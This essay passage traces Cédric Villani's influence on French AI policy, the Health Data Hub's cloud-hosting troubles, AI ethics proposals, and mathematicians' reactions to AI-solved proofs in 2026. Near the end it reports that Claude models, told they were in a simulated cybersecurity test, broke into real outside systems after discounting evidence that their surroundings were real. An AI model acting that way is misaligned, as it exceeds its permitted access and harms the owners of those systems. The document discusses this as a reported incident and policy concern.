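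The third phase of the strategy, also announced that month, concentrates on adoption. Only 13% of small and medium-sized French companies had adopted AI, and the government wants to raise that share to 80% by 2030. It also plans to train 15 million workers. But the Cour found that the announced funding was well below that of the earlier phases, and some of it was not new. For example, €40 million for research chairs had been carried over from the second phase, and €170 million for cloud services and computing was already in another plan.

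### The Health Data Hub

The Villani mission proposed a shared data platform for each priority sector, and health was the obvious place to start. France has unusually complete records of health insurance claims, but Ezratty pointed out that French medical-imaging start-ups were training their software on American data. A law of 24 July 2019 created the Health Data Hub to give researchers and companies simpler, secure access to French health data. The state committed about €80 million to its first phase.

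The Health Data Hub's trouble began with the choice of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its host. According to a 2019 presentation published by the Health Data Hub (2024), the choice was made in February 2019 after a study of security, functions, cost and speed. PYMNTS notes that there was no competitive tender. Critics feared that American authorities could use the Cloud Act, a 2018 law, to demand French medical data from Microsoft. According to a deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale, the anti-corruption association Anticor took the case to the financial prosecutor in March 2021, alleging favouritism.

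The hub opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic. That October the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, said that the data could not legally leave the European Union and that it could not completely rule out a request from American intelligence services. It called for special precautions. The health minister, Olivier Véran, promised a new solution within 18 months, but the deadline passed without one.

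The delay embarrassed the government and also held up research. The hub needed its own copy of the main national health database to be really useful, but in January 2022 the state stopped seeking permission from the data protection authority, CNIL, because it expected a refusal. The health insurance fund continued to supply data without extra staff, and researchers could wait more than six months for access. In December 2023 CNIL accepted Microsoft as host for some health insurance data, but it did not approve a permanent transfer of the full database.

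A 2024 law then required stronger guarantees for sensitive data, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*, and the government planned to have a new host running by summer 2026. On 23 April 2026 the hub, now called the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) in French, chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad. The selection took two and a half months and covered more than 350 technical requirements. No candidate met them all, and some of the security options still had to be built. Scaleway was still seeking SecNumCloud, the state's high-security cloud certification, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. The hub expects to have its copy of the database between late 2026 and early 2027, more than seven years after the law that created the hub.

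Sharing and sovereignty, two of Villani's three words, had come into conflict. The government put speed first and chose an American host, then lost years because the public and the regulators did not trust the arrangement. Villani had said that data protection makes people more willing to share, and the delay supports his point. But the Cour thinks those debating the issue then focused on sovereignty and never weighed the actual risk against the medical benefits of using the data. The hub says its demands will now help French cloud providers improve. Villani had recommended this kind of public purchasing, but it came very late.

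### Villani on Europe's lag

In the abstract of a later talk at the Collège de France, *Building a Europe of artificial intelligence*, Villani tries to explain why a continent that has contributed so much to AI is doing so poorly in it. He describes America as the star of the field and Europe as behind Asia too in many respects. He says laziness is not the only cause. Europe has the raw materials, but its cultural and political fragmentation works against it in a subject that is itself cultural and political. He still thinks a European boom is worth imagining, if Europe can strengthen both its diversity and its unity.

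This is close to Ezratty's point about fragmented markets, though Villani's version is more political. It also makes the problem harder for France to solve, because France can finance institutes and computers but can't create a common European market or a common political will by itself.

Villani discussed the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, in a September 2026 interview with the journalist Clarisse Feletin, Off Investigation's *L'IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis*. He said that each had built a vast economic and political system around AI, with phenomenal human and material resources. Chinese companies, he said, must use AI to raise productivity by 30%. Silicon Valley, eager to prove that the revolution is under way, has adopted the "inhuman" 9-9-6 schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

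## Villani on machine intelligence, ethics and risk

The fifth part of Villani's 2018 report covers ethics, and much of it concerns decisions that nobody can explain. A bank that trains a neural network on past loans can see what goes in and what comes out, but it can't translate the numbers in between into a reason it could give a rejected customer. Villani's team thought it inconceivable that people should accept unexplained decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health.

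### The ethics chapter and what became of it

As a long-term remedy, the team wanted the state to fund research on models that are easier to explain, on interfaces that ordinary users can follow, and on what makes an explanation satisfactory to people. In the meantime, it proposed that a body of qualified experts audit algorithms and databases at the request of a court, a regulator or the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman for civil rights. The experts could sometimes do this without reading the code. For example, they could send a lending system thousands of invented applicants who differed only in sex or address, and compare the answers. Such a test can reveal discrimination even in a system that its makers can't explain.

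Audits mostly catch harm after it has happened, so the team also proposed a "discrimination impact assessment" for developers to carry out in advance, modelled on the one the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Developers would be judging their own product, which is an obvious weakness. A national ethics committee would lead public debate and publish opinions, as a similar committee had done for medicine and biology since 1983. For autonomous weapons, the team suggested an observatory to monitor their spread, like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

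In an interview two days before publication, Paris Normandie's *Notre système scolaire est trop dur, pas assez bienveillant* (2018), Villani said the hardest question about AI in health was who would control the databases. He added that projects in every field failed because of governance, even when they had the money. The later history of the Health Data Hub fits that remark well.

France followed the advice on the committee most closely. A pilot version began work in December 2019, and a permanent one replaced it in 2024. In 2020 the government also created PEReN, an office of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. PEReN is close to the proposed body of auditors, but it works for public authorities, so someone who suspects discrimination can't simply ask it for an audit. France did not make the discrimination assessment compulsory. Defence minister Florence Parly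 ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2019. Her ministry's ethics committee also rejected them in 2021, but accepted weapons with some autonomy under human command.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned several of these ideas into legal obligations. People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, gain a right to an explanation of the system's role. Public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score borrowers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Act is weaker than Villani's proposals on audits, because most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. It does not cover military uses. The main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in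 some cases until August 2028.

The Act goes further than the report does on the most powerful general-purpose models. The code of practice for developers of these models lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. When Villani's team wrote about staying in control, they meant keeping humans responsible for decisions by the police, the courts and the army, not preventing a system from escaping its developers.

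### "A formula, nothing but a formula"

Villani's definition of AI has hardly changed since the mission. In 2018 he defined AI as any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for humans. He knew this was vague, since it doesn't specify who "one" is or what counts as "would have thought". In his July 2026 interview with Regards, he added that the technique must also attract buzz, since people stop calling a technique AI once it no longer impresses them. He uses this condition to argue that AI is a political and social category as much as a scientific one.

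The definition leaves open whether machines think, because software can meet it just by doing the task. Villani has been equally consistent on that question. In 2018 he said that current algorithms contained no intelligence. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a column for CDScope, a magazine of the public financial institution Caisse des dépôts, describing an intelligent being as one that thinks and draws on its experience and sensations to find a way through a problem. ChatGPT did none of this, he wrote, and was a sophisticated mathematical formula that used statistics and a body of texts to produce answers. He did not dismiss it as unimportant, and he found it hard to predict how far AI would disrupt daily life and civilisation.

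By 2026 Villani was objecting to the use of "réfléchir" (to think or reflect) for language models. He told Regards that a program wants, seeks and desires nothing, and that such words imply it has intentions. This is useful advice about language but a weaker argument about what machines can do. A chess program beats its opponents without wanting to win. A brain could in principle be described with equations too, so being a formula does not rule out thought.

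Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, a younger mathematician who took part in the same interview, focused more on what the systems had begun to do. He described "agentic" AI, which can launch tasks, modify files and operate other software, and expected it to be the next kind to reach the general public. His political worries concerned slower changes, such as mental dependence on machines and the concentration of power.

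Villani agreed that language models had transformed programming. He said that even very experienced programmers admitted they were impressed, and that weaker ones could now attempt work that had been far beyond them. But he doubted that companies were saving as much time as it seemed, because they still had to test and debug the code and check that it met their needs. He also saw an arms race in cybersecurity, where AI helps both attackers and defenders, and both may spend more just to stay where they were. These remarks extend a point he made to Paris Normandie in 2018, when he said that people promptly fill whatever time a new technique saves, and noted that we spend no less time travelling than our ancestors did, despite faster transport.

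His other concern in the Regards interview, new at least in emphasis, was that AI could take away the pleasure of understanding. He thought a civilisation that automated even the pleasure of thinking would be strange. Two months later, he and 24 other mathematicians based a public protest on a similar worry.

### Between Alexandre and Devillers

Villani's views can be compared with those of two well-known French commentators. Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon by training who founded the health website Doctissimo, expects superintelligence soon, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. He considers it urgent to work out how humans can keep up. His 2017 book *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences") presented AI as a competitor to the human brain. He argued that schools were unprepared for cheap machine intelligence and that people might eventually have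 to enhance their brains to compete with it.

Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, has dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing. She studies emotion in speech and how people interact with machines, and has long warned that people attribute feelings to systems that only imitate having them. This makes users easy to influence, whether or not the machine is intelligent. She also sat on the pilot ethics committee that resulted from the Villani report's proposal.

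She can think that companies exaggerate their products and still fear what those products will do. *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026) reports that she warned on the parliamentary channel Public Sénat in early December 2026 that AI without safeguards is heading for major risks. The programme also discussed whether AI could escape its creators and who would hold power in a world it dominated.

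Villani is closer to Devillers on what machines are, but closer to Alexandre on how much change they may bring. According to ActuIA, in a 2024 discussion with the essayist Gaspard Koenig he called AI a fascinating subject but considered global inequality and the ecological crisis more pressing.

Villani's disagreement with Alexandre depends largely on whether a system that performs well without understanding must eventually reach a limit. If it must, superintelligence is unlikely to come from larger versions of today's models. Mathematics is an unusually good test because it has hard problems and clear standards of success, and Villani, as a mathematician, can judge the results.

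### Proofs that few people understand

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. On 6 October the company released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. It also reports that 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for work at this level.

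Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal versions of its Claude models. The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it matters because those zeros govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science.

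Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, were counterexamples, so the results don't support the objection that a computer is simply good at trying cases until it finds an exception to a conjecture. The release also didn't depend on enormous computing power for each problem. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model failed on most of the approximately 4,000 problems it received, but these were major open problems that human mathematicians had also failed to solve.

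Whatever AI systems lack, it has not kept them from the hardest problems in mathematics. Even if a program is only a formula, as Villani says, it can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. This removes the easiest reason for dismissing Alexandre, but it doesn't show that he is right about superintelligence in general, since few other fields allow answers to be checked so cleanly.

By then Villani had taken up a different argument, about what people lose. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models could solve major problems in many fields, but objected that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

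Famous problems used to be good measures of progress because a solution almost always contained new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss these ideas, simplify them and connect them to earlier work, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution and leave that work to others, who may not do it. The signatories also complained of rushed papers that failed to credit earlier work, and they feared that mathematicians would no longer pass ideas on to students. They saw the same danger in other scientific and creative professions, where years of training produce understanding as well as a final product.

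NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford, who also signed the declaration, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was not written for humans. These reactions came after two weeks, though, and difficult human proofs can take years to absorb.

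In France the protest went further. The board of the Société Mathématique de France objected to the plundering of earlier research, the energy cost and the portrayal of mathematics as a field for bounty hunters. Manach (2026) reports in *L'IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* that more than half the members of a new association for human mathematics refuse to use AI at all. Villani doesn't seem to have gone that far. The declaration he signed says that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study, and in October the headline of *Cédric Villani salue l'IA* (Vernet, 2026) quoted him calling AI a mathematical revolution unprecedented in four centuries.

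Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections would not age well. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding keeps changing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He suggested that interpreting an AI's proof might likewise take many mathematicians. The comparison is only partly fair, because people wrote each part of the classification, so somebody presumably understood that part at the time, which may not be true of a proof that AI drafted.

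The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position between the two. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. That possibility is the main difficulty for the declaration, because if AI can also explain proofs, teach them and find uses for them, the argument that mathematics needs human understanding to progress becomes weaker. That would leave the argument Villani made in July, that understanding is a pleasure worth keeping for its own sake.

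By the end of October he was openly alarmed. Dufeigneux reports that he conceded scientists had been naive and warned of the "replacement" of mathematicians. His view of what a program is has stayed the same, but his estimate of what AI can do to a skilled profession has clearly changed, since in 2018 he favoured cooperation between doctors and algorithms over replacement.

### Present harms and loss of control

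Most of the harms that Villani's team discussed in 2018 were already possible, such as biased loan decisions or workers taking orders from machines. Devillers's work on emotional manipulation has a similar focus, whereas Alexandre is concerned mainly with systems that don't yet exist. People who want to prioritize present harms often argue that talk of future AI distracts from them. This argument is strongest if the two kinds of risk are far apart in time.

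Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

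Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize Problems. He thinks that time has come, and he is impatient with people who keep moving the threshold.

Villani does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, though he treated machine takeover as a myth at the December 2017 hearing. The 2026 declaration uses the vocabulary of AI safety for a different problem. Safety researchers usually call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, whereas the medallists meant that the goals of AI companies conflict with those of mathematicians. They assumed that humans would stay in control of AI and expected the outcome to depend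 largely on "the humans in control of this new technology".

Villani has become more demanding of scientists and politicians. In IRIS's April 2026 interview, *The central role of the scientist is that of a sentinel*, he said that scientists' job is to keep watch. He used to believe that politicians mainly needed better scientific information to make good decisions, but now thinks courage matters most, according to *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*, Public Sénat's page for his October programme.

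Villani's remark that a program desires nothing would not be a sufficient reply to people who fear loss of control. Claude's developers found that the models had entered other people's computers while pursuing their tasks, and they did not need to settle whether the models wanted anything to find this. A system can do that kind of damage if it is capable, has access to the outside world and keeps working towards an objective after it should have stopped.
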